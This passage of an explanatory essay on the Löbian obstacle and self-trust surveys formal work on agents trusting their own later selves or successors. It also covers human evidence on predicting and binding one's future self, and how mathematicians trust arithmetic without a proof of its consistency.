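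Foley also thought that self-trust puts pressure on a person to trust others. Other people have faculties much like hers and shaped many of her opinions, so it would be odd for her to trust herself but give their opinions no weight. He applied similar reasoning to a person's own past and future opinions.

Epistemic circularity is a broader problem than the Löbian obstacle, since it affects eyesight and memory as well as proof. It is also less destructive, because a circular check of one's eyesight can fail, and the person learns something when it does. A formal system that proves its own soundness schema also proves every other sentence, so the proof is no evidence that the system is sound.

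Alston and Foley both give a good answer to the charge that trusting oneself without proof is irrational, but their answers apply less well to deliberately building a successor. Alston's practical argument depends on people being unable to stop using perception and memory, whereas a designer who doubts a new machine can leave it switched off. Foley's argument from similarity is strong for a student or a colleague, and gets weaker the less the successor's faculties resemble one's own.

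### Do probabilities explain how people escape Löb's theorem?

Probabilities block the usual proof of Löb's theorem. The proof repeatedly combines a sentence A and a conditional "if A, then B", both of which the system has proved, to prove B. This step can fail if "proved" is replaced with "at least 99 per cent probable". If A and "if A, then B" are each 99 per cent probable, B may be only 98 per cent probable. Confidence can fall further with each step, so the proof no longer works.

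People hold beliefs with less than full confidence, which may be part of how they avoid the problem. They might also escape Löb's theorem because they reason imperfectly. The derivation in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* needs an idealised reasoner as well as self-referential sentences. The paper points out that most people can handle the sentences, but they plainly fall short of the ideal. Someone can believe the axioms of arithmetic for a lifetime without believing most of what follows from them, and people are often wrong about what they believe. Imperfect reasoning would be no use as a solution for a designer who wanted a machine to reason well.

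Blocking the proof still leaves open how a good reasoner could trust itself, and several researchers have tried to show that.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made the first attempt in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They wanted a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. They required that if the system's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does. They proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this condition for every sentence and obeys the axioms of probability.

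Because of the words "strictly between", the system can know its own probabilities as precisely as we like, but never exactly. Take the sentence S, "the system's probability for S is below one half". If the system gave S a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that this number was below one half, and therefore certain of S, so its probability would be 1 instead of 0.3. If it gave S a probability of 0.7, it would be certain that S was false, so its probability would be 0 instead of 0.7. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. The system can be certain that the number is between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range around one half, but it can't tell whether the number is slightly below one half.

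This leaves the system with a false belief about itself. One example involves the sentence "the system's probability for this sentence is below 1". By the same kind of reasoning, its probability has to be 1, so the system is certain that the probability is below 1. It is wrong, but by less than any positive fraction. That error is much smaller than the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction, whose agent believed that standard set theory was inconsistent. But the theorem shows only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, and Demski and colleagues point out that no feasible computation could produce it. The theorem also covers only what a system believes about itself at one moment, with no new evidence and no later self.

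In the 2013 LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky accepted that tiny margins of probability might well remove the Löbian obstacle, but replied that people find out this sort of thing by knowing what the obstacle is. That is a fair defence of having studied it. It doesn't show that anyone needs the theory to trust well, since people were relying on uncertain judgements long before Löb proved his theorem.

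### Trusting what the same algorithm will believe later

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, deals with later selves. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps revising them as it sees more proofs. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices, so a sentence with a probability of 70% costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader who can compute a strategy reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

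The paper's self-trust theorem is a close relative of van Fraassen's principle. Write Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, and choose some later day m. Leaving out some technicalities, the theorem is:

Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > p) is at least about p, once n is large

So if the inductor supposes that its later self will give A a probability above 80 per cent, it will now give A a probability of roughly 80 per cent or more, even without knowing how its later self will reach that view. This holds for the same reason that Ruth lost her $10. If today's prices regularly failed to defer to later prices, a trader could repeatedly buy now and sell later at a profit. The full theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, because sentences like S above would cause trouble at an exact boundary.

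This is the most direct formal answer so far to how a reasoner could trust thinking it has not yet done. The earlier self can defer without working through the later self's reasoning, even though the later self may have seen many more proofs and spent far longer on the question. But the guarantee holds in the limit, and the theorem doesn't specify a day by which the deference becomes reliable. As Demski and colleagues say, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

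More importantly, the theorem covers only the later beliefs of the *same algorithm*, running as designed. It guarantees nothing if somebody edits the code or the reasoner replaces itself with something cleverer. In Briggs's terms, it describes a later self who gets better evidence and never takes the drug. People's ordinary trust in their later selves has to allow for fatigue, forgetting and drink, so it is less secure than the trust the theorem supports but covers more cases.

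### A weaker kind of endorsement

Nik Weaver kept proof as the basis for action but changed what a proof permits. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, he imagines a machine that may act only after establishing some sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still can't act, because it can't infer A from "A is provable". It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows in advance that every line will be correct.

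Letting the machine also act when it proves "A is provable" deals with the assistant, but Weaver shows that this isn't enough. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable". Either should be enough for it to act, yet it may be unable to prove which one holds. Or it might prove that it can prove a claim for each whole number separately, and still be unable to prove the claim for all numbers together.

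Weaver's solution distinguishes being provable in a particular formal system from being *assertible*, which means having a perfect rational justification. His rules let a reasoner infer "A is assertible" from A. They omit the general principle that whatever is assertible is true, because accepting it would mean vouching in advance for every justification, including those that rely on the principle itself. He also drops the law that every sentence is either true or false where assertibility is concerned. With these restrictions, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible.

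If a designer lets the machine act on assertible sentences, the machine can use its assistant's results without rechecking them. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible.

But the machine can't, in general, infer A from "A is assertible". The designer decides that assertibility is good enough for action, and the reason for that decision depends on the arithmetic being sound. That may be quite acceptable, since mathematicians are confident about arithmetic. Similarly, a junior doctor may be allowed to act on a consultant's instructions because somebody else at the hospital has judged that the arrangement is safe.

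### When would an agent leave its own design alone?

A 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues considers choices instead of beliefs, and gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to modify itself. Its agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew what situation it would be in.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan, covering every possible observation, in a single calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, because it could include in its original plan any behaviour that rewriting itself would produce. The paper calls this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and has no later self to trust.

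A second version chooses each action as the need arises, which is more realistic but means an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent will press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press wiped before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it may end up with only $5. Such an agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself. The researchers can rule that out by assuming that these coordination failures don't occur, but they acknowledge that the agent then trusts itself because of a bold assumption that its decisions are good.

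Their best theorem gives the agent something closer to a reason. The agent knows the procedure by which its later self will choose, without knowing what the choice will be, and concludes that it has nothing to gain by overriding it. This needs several assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one situation, and can't set off further modifications.
- Forcing a later action has the same value as having the later self choose that action anyway.
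- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
- The agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew which action was best.

The researchers think the last of these is too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also be able to reason about its own probabilities, which brings back the difficulties that Christiano and his co-authors were trying to handle.

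They expect that later work can relax the limit on self-modification, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. An agent can try a temporary change and see how it goes. But some consequences of a permanent change will always lie in the future, so the agent can never fully find out whether the change was a good idea.

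## How well do people predict and keep faith with their later selves?

A woman of 30 who starts paying into a pension relies on her later self to keep up the payments, to care about roughly the same things at 65, and to know more by then about what she needs. Any one of these can fail on its own. She might still want the retirement she planned but never get round to saving for it, or she might save diligently for a life she no longer wants. The argument from human precedent assumes that such reliance usually works out well enough, and psychologists and economists have tested parts of that claim.

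### Expecting to stay the same

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages know they have changed a lot but expect to change little from now on. They recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television show about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire. Each was then randomly assigned to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

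The researchers compared what people of each age predicted with what people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared what 30-year-olds expected of their thirties with what 40-year-olds remembered of theirs. People predicted less change than their elders recalled. The same gap appeared when 2,717 people rated the importance of values such as security and success, and when 7,130 people answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, holidays and hobby. For values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older people but remained in the over-fifties.

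The older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, complained that the claim relied on memories instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from a separate survey that had tested 3,808 American adults twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the two tests was 0.52. The French participants' recollections gave 0.51 and their predictions 0.65, so they seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

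That comparison is weak because two personality tests taken years apart differ partly through day-to-day variation in how people answer. Someone who rates her present and future selves in one sitting is in the same mood for both. Real change was therefore probably smaller than 0.52, which would make the predictions more accurate and the memories less accurate. The researchers had no such check for values. They hardly needed one for best friends, since few people falsely remember having had a different best friend.

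Berreby reported another objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of your five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing within ten years. You should answer "the same" for each, because that is the likelier outcome, but the chance that at least one will change is 83 per cent. Someone who predicts no change on all five questions may still expect one of the answers to be wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues had collected graded answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and simplified them for the main analysis. With the graded answers the gap was still statistically significant, but the standardised effect fell from 0.19 to 0.06. Ellenberg's point may well explain some of that fall. The gap also appeared in a follow-up to which his objection doesn't apply, in which 1,163 people said only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person".

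Later studies suggest that the illusion isn't universal. In four studies reported in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they recalled, but Chinese participants expected about as much. The British participants also felt further from their past selves, and people seem to treat this distance as a sign of how much they have changed. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers a different explanation for young adults. People aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but didn't expect this to continue, which roughly matches how people change on average. Some may have been reporting what they believe about growing up in general, without remembering or predicting much about themselves.

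Quoidbach and colleagues also tried to show that the illusion costs people money. They split 170 people into two groups. One group said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the other said what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago next week. The averages were $129 and $80, respectively. But nobody had to pay, and the gap could partly reflect the bands' ageing rather than changes in their fans' tastes. Taken together, the evidence suggests that many people, at least in the West, expect to change somewhat less than they will, but nobody has measured the size of the error well.

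### How much people do change

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimated how average levels of five broad personality traits change between the ages of 15 and 90. Extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations, so the average 90-year-old is less extraverted than roughly three-quarters of 15-year-olds. Openness falls by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rises by 0.48. These traits change about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem.

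The researchers also asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. All five personality traits were among the seven that people rated most stable. The question was about people in general, so the result doesn't replicate the end-of-history illusion. But Wright and colleagues note that people usually expect others to change more than they will themselves, so asking about people in general should have made change easier to notice.

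Even the fall in extraversion is only about a hundredth of a standard deviation a year. That is too little to matter to someone leaving a decision to next month's self, though it might matter to someone signing a 30-year contract. It fits Sinick's 2013 remark that people's goals change but not drastically, although the surveys mostly measure temperament rather than goals. Their closest measure of a value is how important people say religion is to them, and its average level changed less over the lifespan than that of any of the other 31 measures the researchers put on a common scale. But the average would also stay the same if as many people lost their faith as found it, and each of them would then have a later self whom the earlier one might have regretted.

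### Does the later self know better?

On questions of fact, a later self has usually seen what happened, and under van Fraassen's reflection principle people should defer to it. People also rely on their later selves to know what they will want, which the present self often judges poorly. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. Only next week's appetite should have mattered, but people's hunger when choosing significantly affected what they picked. If the aim was for people to get the snack they would want, it would have been better to let them choose when they received it.

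*Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* reports a study in which lunches ordered in advance had about 100 fewer calories, or 10 per cent, than lunches ordered to eat immediately. Someone ordering at the counter knows how hungry she is, but she may care less about her health than she did that morning or will later that afternoon. If so, her later self has better information but, by her own usual standards, worse priorities. Her earlier self can then trust the later self's beliefs about how hungry she is without having a reason to let it choose the meal.

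### Paying for protection from yourself

Some people distrust their later selves enough to restrict them. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a small bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to design a savings account. Customers chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw until they reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so a customer who trusted her later self would have had no financial reason to open it.

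Ashraf and colleagues offered the account to 710 randomly chosen customers, and 202 opened one. The account had no extra charge, but 167 of the 202 paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. The researchers had earlier asked customers whether they would prefer 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 in six months or 300 in seven. Some were impatient about the present but patient about the future, which suggests that they would keep putting off saving. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the estimate was imprecise. Among men the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

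After a year, the savings of customers who were offered the account had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, a difference equal to 81 per cent of what they had saved beforehand. A third group received the same home visit and encouragement to save, but wasn't offered the account. The average difference between this group and the customers offered the account could have been due to chance, although those with the offer were more likely to increase their savings by at least a fifth. Some customers may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives. The researchers found little sign that wives were hiding money from husbands, but couldn't rule out pressure from the wider household.

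The account worked much less well for many of those who opened it. About half paid in nothing after the opening deposit, and of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within the year. More encouragingly, of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money in. They were then free to spend it, so their later selves seem to have agreed with the plan.

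In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a stricter arrangement with 913 people living near another bank on Mindanao. Customers designed their own schedule of regular deposits and chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they broke it. Of those offered this account, 27 per cent accepted, and offering it raised average savings three times as much as offering an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues designed. But 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted, most of them straight after opening the account. They lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

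John's explanation is that these customers knew they needed a penalty but set it too low to change what they did. People who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. So even to choose an effective penalty, people have to predict their later behaviour fairly accurately. In an earlier experiment that John reviews, smokers in the Philippines could sign a contract to deposit savings that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months, and 66 per cent of those who signed failed the test.

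We can also read too much into people's willingness to bind themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts about gym attendance in an experiment with 1,248 people. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, though hardly anyone can need both. Fewer people wanted contracts after receiving information that made them more aware of their inconsistency. Some of the apparent demand for commitment may therefore come from confusion, or from a wish to please whoever is offering it.

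### Plans, habits and promises

Most ways people keep faith with their earlier intentions are less restrictive than a locked account. The simplest is to plan when and where to act. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, cites large trials in which asking people for such a plan made them more likely to vote or get vaccinated. But a person has to do those things only once, while a plan to exercise has to be followed on hundreds of evenings.

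Habits and inertia can help people keep to an earlier decision, because someone who acts automatically doesn't have to decide again each time. In a scheme by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, which Ashraf and colleagues describe, American employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. They could leave whenever they liked, but most stayed, which took no willpower because they didn't have to do anything. Over 40 months, their savings rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income.

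A promise to yourself is weaker than it sounds because you can always release yourself from it. You can't release yourself from a promise to someone else, and that person can also check whether you keep it. In many poor countries, for example, people join savings groups in which everyone pays in a fixed sum at each meeting and members take turns collecting the total. Members who skip a payment have to face their neighbours.

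Ulysses needed other people too. Besides having himself tied to the mast, he had to order his crew to ignore him if he begged to be released, and to block their ears so that they wouldn't hear the song. (Writers on constitutions often borrow the story to explain why a nation would limit its own future governments.) The crew had an easy moral problem, because Ulysses wanted the same thing before and after the song and would be grateful once the ship was past the island.

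### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self and no longer as him. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

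Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel she was still bound. Only the person who receives a promise can release you from it. If the young man has in some important sense ceased to exist, nobody can release her. The young man also foresaw this request and told her how to treat it, much as Ulysses instructed his crew.

But unlike Ulysses, the nobleman never returns to his earlier view and thanks her. The middle-aged man she is married to may think until he dies that he was a fool at 25. He can also say that the young man had no right to declare in advance that any change of mind would be corruption, because under that rule nothing he learned in 25 years could count, including the discovery that the peasants would be worse off with the land.

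It is more useful for the wife to ask why her husband changed his mind than which of the two men is really her husband. If he has found out that the gift would ruin the people it was supposed to help, agreeing would serve the young man's purpose, though it would break the letter of her promise. If he has simply got used to being rich, she has good reason to refuse. Briggs draws a similar distinction for beliefs, between a later self who has gained evidence and one who has taken a drug. The distinction is much harder to apply to values, because there may be no agreed fact that would show which self was right. A man who comes to care more about his own children and less about strangers hasn't necessarily made a mistake or discovered anything. The wife also has to judge by her own values, which may have drifted over the same years.

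### Choosing for someone whose values you don't share yet

The nobleman knew what he might turn into, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices where people don't. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could only learn by having it, such as how an unfamiliar fruit tastes. It is personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Having a child is often both. A couple deciding whether to have one can't work out how good it would be by imagining it, because they lack the experience and because their later selves, who would live with the result, would have different priorities.

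People deciding whether to have a child could ask parents, but Paul's vampire example shows the difficulty with that. In it, you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say that they love it and would never go back. But they are judging the change with the preferences it gave them. Their satisfaction is good evidence that you would be satisfied too, but much weaker evidence that you now have reason to become someone who is satisfied by that life. The same doubt applies to any successor who approves of the handover that produced it. It is a smaller worry for the Philippine savers, since having some money in the bank probably didn't change what they valued.

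Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Richard Pettigrew gives a more systematic answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves as something like a group making a joint decision. Each self gives every outcome a value, and the person chooses by a weighted average of those values. Future selves count because they will live with the result. Past selves can count too, partly because the present self benefits from their sacrifices.

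The nobleman's decision shows how this would work. To keep it simple, count only two of his selves and invent some numbers:

| | Young self | Middle-aged self |
|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 |
| Keep the land | 0 | 6 |

If both selves count equally, giving the land away scores 6 and keeping it scores 3. If the young self gets only a fifth of the weight, giving it away scores 3.6 and keeping it scores 4.8. Keeping the land scores higher once the young self's weight falls below two-sevenths. Pettigrew's method makes clear what the two men disagree about, but they could agree to use it and still disagree about the weights, since each has an obvious reason to favour himself. Another problem is that the method assumes a 10 for one self means as much as a 10 for another. A young man filling in the right-hand column also has to predict values he doesn't yet hold, and people who expect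 to stay much as they are will enter values too close to their current ones.

People trust their later selves every day over short periods, mostly without trouble, and many savers stuck to their plans. But they let a later self decide only some things and keep others out of its reach, and they often misjudge where to draw the line. When it matters, they bring in a bank, a spouse or a crew. The evidence that this trust works well enough therefore applies mainly to people who have others around them to enforce a plan or notice when it has gone wrong. It is a much weaker guide to how well a reasoner would do with only its own later selves to rely on.

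## How do mathematicians and scientists rely on successors without proof?

Mathematicians are more likely than anyone to insist on a proof before trusting a way of reasoning. Löb's theorem is about the formal systems they use, and in the early twentieth century some of them looked for a guarantee that those systems were safe. They didn't get the guarantee they wanted, but they kept training students and building on one another's theorems. This makes mathematics the closest human parallel to the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper.

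### Frege, Hilbert and Gödel

The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. One of them, Basic Law V, implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In June 1902, when the second volume of his main work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection is a member of itself if and only if it isn't, which is a contradiction. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so deriving a sentence in Frege's system no longer gave anyone a reason to believe it.

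Frege had already named Basic Law V in 1893 as the one place where a dispute might arise. He hurriedly wrote an appendix with a weaker version of the law, but logicians later showed that this version also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. Other people made the repairs that lasted. Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908, for example, let a mathematician form a new collection by picking members out of an existing one, but not out of everything at once. Meanwhile, people kept using arithmetic. They had trusted it before Frege tried to justify it, and his failure gave them little reason to trust it less.

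It did make mathematicians worry about which other methods might be unsafe. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to keep the powerful methods and prove them consistent using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* identifies this reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic, a system that doesn't refer to infinite sets. Gödel's second theorem ended the plan in that form, because it showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and primitive recursive arithmetic proves nothing that Peano arithmetic doesn't.

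Hilbert asked for more than the agents in the first section did. He wanted a weak, uncontroversial reasoner to certify a stronger one, whereas agent A1 only aimed to certify one as strong as itself.

Most mathematicians carried on as before. Chow says that, if pressed, they will usually name ZFC (the set theory ZF plus one axiom) as the foundation of their subject. But most can't state its axioms precisely, let alone show that their own proofs follow from them. So a professor who teaches a student to prove theorems usually passes on a way of working that neither has written down as a formal system.

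### What Gentzen proved

There are proofs that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The simplest is that the whole numbers satisfy all its axioms, and nothing can satisfy a contradiction. This is as rigorous as most proofs in mathematics, but it treats the whole numbers as a completed infinite collection, which is the kind of assumption the sceptics worried about.

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen, who became Hilbert's assistant, found a proof of Peano arithmetic's consistency that assumes less. Chow retells it as a game played with sentences of arithmetic. You start with some sentences on a board and win by getting a plainly true one, such as "18 is greater than 17", onto it. If you point to a sentence of the form "some number has this property", you choose the number, but if the form is "every number has this property", your opponent chooses. So you can win with "every number has a larger one",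 because you can answer any number your opponent picks with the next. Gentzen showed how to construct a winning strategy for every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves. Nobody can win with "0 = 1", so Peano arithmetic doesn't prove it.

The hard part is showing that the games always end. Gentzen tracked them using ordinals, which Chow writes as nested lists of brackets. The list ((( ))) comes above (( )), (( ),) and every longer list of that kind. Someone counting down from ((( ))) might drop to a list with a million entries and have a million steps to go, but she will eventually reach the bottom. Gentzen needed the principle that no computer program can produce smaller and smaller lists forever. As with the hydra game, Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular depth of nesting, but not for all depths together.

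Everything else in the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, so someone who accepts that system plus the principle about descending lists can certify Peano arithmetic. Baez (2011) explains in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that this combination is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic, since each proves things the other can't. So a reasoner can certify another without being stronger in every respect, although A1 was stronger in every respect when it reasoned in T+1. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that Gentzen's combination is consistent. If it could, it could use his result to prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

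Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone would find a contradiction in arithmetic, and that Gentzen's only support for his principle was that it seemed self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen did argue for the principle, using a kind of induction that mathematicians accept every day. They accepted without complaint a far stronger induction in the proof of a famous theorem about networks. Chow can make sense of the objection only if Voevodsky required a consistency proof to use a strictly weaker system, and by that standard no consistency proof for arithmetic could succeed. Chow adds that a system's proof of its own consistency wouldn't reassure anyone who doubted the system, since they would doubt the proof too.

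### Does accepting arithmetic commit you to its soundness?

Perhaps mathematicians don't need a separate reason to think arithmetic is sound, because accepting arithmetic already commits them to its soundness. The philosopher Walter Dean calls this idea the *implicit commitment thesis*. It holds that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms don't prove. The usual candidates are the theory's consistency and its soundness schema. (Logicians also call this schema a "reflection principle", but it is different from van Fraassen's.) If the thesis is right, a teacher who accepts arithmetic already has a reason to trust whatever her students correctly derive from it.

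*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) argues for a version of this that starts from mathematical certainty, which Brauer defines as having no mathematical grounds for doubt.

1. Suppose you are certain of some axioms but have grounds to doubt the statement "if these axioms prove S, then S".
2. Then there is a plausible scenario in which the axioms prove S, but S is false.
3. If S follows from the axioms and is false, at least one axiom is false in that scenario too.
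4. But you are certain of the axioms, so there is no such scenario, and you have no grounds for the doubt.

You also have to recognise that the formal description of the axioms describes what you accept. Otherwise you could be certain of every axiom without realising that the statement was about them.

The argument depends heavily on certainty, since slight doubts about many premises can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Brauer's example is Robinson arithmetic, a system so weak that it has no general rule of induction. It is hard to think of a mathematical reason to doubt this system, but mathematicians also trust one another on claims that are much less certain.

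Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, reach a similar conclusion without certainty. They make two assumptions about what a person who accepts a theory is committed to. First, rewriting the axioms doesn't change her commitments if a simple, checkable procedure turns proofs from either set of axioms into proofs from the other. Second, if her axioms can easily be seen to include a statement for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on, she is committed to the statement for all numbers.

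For a given property F, her theory can prove the statement "if proof number 5 proves that 7 has F, then 7 has F". If proof number 5 does prove that 7 has F, she can use that proof, and if it doesn't, a calculation will show that it doesn't. The same goes for every other pair of numbers. She can therefore add all these statements to her axioms without being able to prove anything new, so by the first assumption her commitments stay the same. By the second, she is now committed to the general claim that whenever *any* proof shows that *any* number has F, that number has F. This is a form of the soundness schema, and Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving all of it. Neither assumption alone would take her beyond the original theory, at least for standard theories like Peano arithmetic, so the extra strength comes from combining them.

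Dean objects that some respectable views of mathematics justify a particular theory and nothing beyond it. On William Tait's account of finitism, the finitist's methods go exactly as far as primitive recursive arithmetic. Daniel Isaacson treats Peano arithmetic as a similar natural stopping point. If either view is coherent, a person can accept the theory without accepting anything stronger. Brauer answers that Tait's finitist can't recognise a general description of her own methods as something she accepts, so his version of the thesis doesn't apply to her. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the most general form of the thesis, and defends a slightly weaker one. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, examines a sample of the arguments for the thesis and finds them all inadequate. Heck suggests treating a proof of soundness as an explanation of why the schema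 is true, rather than a reason to believe it.

Even if the thesis is right, it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. A teacher who makes her commitment to T explicit moves up to T+1, but a student who does the same also reaches T+1, so the teacher still can't endorse the student. Łełyk and Nicolai extend their commitments through infinitely many such levels, but someone at any given level can still endorse only the levels below it.

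The thesis may explain why nobody notices the limitation. A mathematician has no fixed level. If someone asks whether she trusts the system she has just used, she says yes and moves up a level, and nobody asks often enough for these moves to matter. A designer who wanted a machine to do this would have to specify which moves it may make, and that specification would amount to a formal system with the same limitation.

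### What the confidence rests on

Mathematicians were confident in arithmetic long before anyone formulated the implicit commitment thesis, and few of them have studied Gentzen's proof. Much of their confidence comes from intuition. People feel they understand the whole numbers, and the axioms seem plainly true of those numbers. Frege had the same kind of support for Basic Law V, though his was weaker and he had been uneasy about the law.

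They also have a long record of using arithmetic without meeting a contradiction, but that record covers only proofs short enough for someone to have written down. A cautious person might ask for a proof that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction shorter than some enormous length. Chow reports that if certain conjectures are right, any such proof in a much weaker system would be far longer than the contradictions it ruled out, so it might not persuade that person to stop looking for a contradiction.

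Finally, mathematicians expect to be able to recover from a contradiction. Chow thinks that if someone found one, they would analyse it and move to another system that avoided it. They already have a range of weaker systems, and reverse mathematics, the study of which theorems need which axioms. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *PA inconsistencies* pointed out that the repair might have to be more extensive. A contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also undermine some formulation of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result taught early in a mathematics degree. Frege's case supports both views. His own patch failed and a lasting repair took years, but almost everything people used arithmetic for survived.

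Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, tested this confidence in September 2011 when he announced that he could prove Peano arithmetic inconsistent, along with a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic. He had doubted the principle of induction for decades. He even questioned whether 80 to the power of 5,000 exists, the number of different pages someone could type with 80 symbols in 5,000 spaces. Baez wrote on his blog on 27 September that almost no mathematicians believed arithmetic was inconsistent. He bet that Nelson had made a mistake, but he couldn't follow the technical part and asked readers for help.

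Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had already found the weak point. The complexity of a number is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Nelson relied on Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a consistent theory can't prove that any particular number has a complexity above a certain limit. That limit has to be large enough to allow for a program that checks the theory's proofs. Nelson's argument used a series of restricted versions of one theory, each able to prove the consistency of the one before it, and applied the same limit to all of them. But a program that checks proofs in a restricted version has to specify the restriction. With so many versions, some of these programs must be too long for the limit, so Chaitin's theorem no longer applies.

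Nelson at first replied that Tao had misread him. Tao explained the point twice more, and Daniel Tausk found the same error independently. On 1 October Nelson thanked them both and withdrew the claim. Digitopoly's *Online science and the speed of review* (2011) attributes this quick resolution partly to a public forum that hadn't existed when Nelson was working out his ideas. Raatikainen (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, doubted that Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, because some of what they said about Chaitin's theorem seemed to him plainly false. Nelson ended his withdrawal notice, *inconsistency of P* (2011), by saying that the consistency of arithmetic "remains an open problem".

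The episode shows how little mathematicians' trust in arithmetic depended on a formal guarantee. Baez expected a mistake before he knew where it was, and during the excitement a commenter in *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* still put the chance that arithmetic is consistent at about 99.5 per cent. Despite this confidence, at least two experts read Nelson's outline closely enough to identify a specific step that failed, and Nelson accepted their judgement on its merits. But because his claim was wrong, the episode doesn't show how well mathematicians would cope with a real contradiction.

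### Trusting work that nobody can check alone

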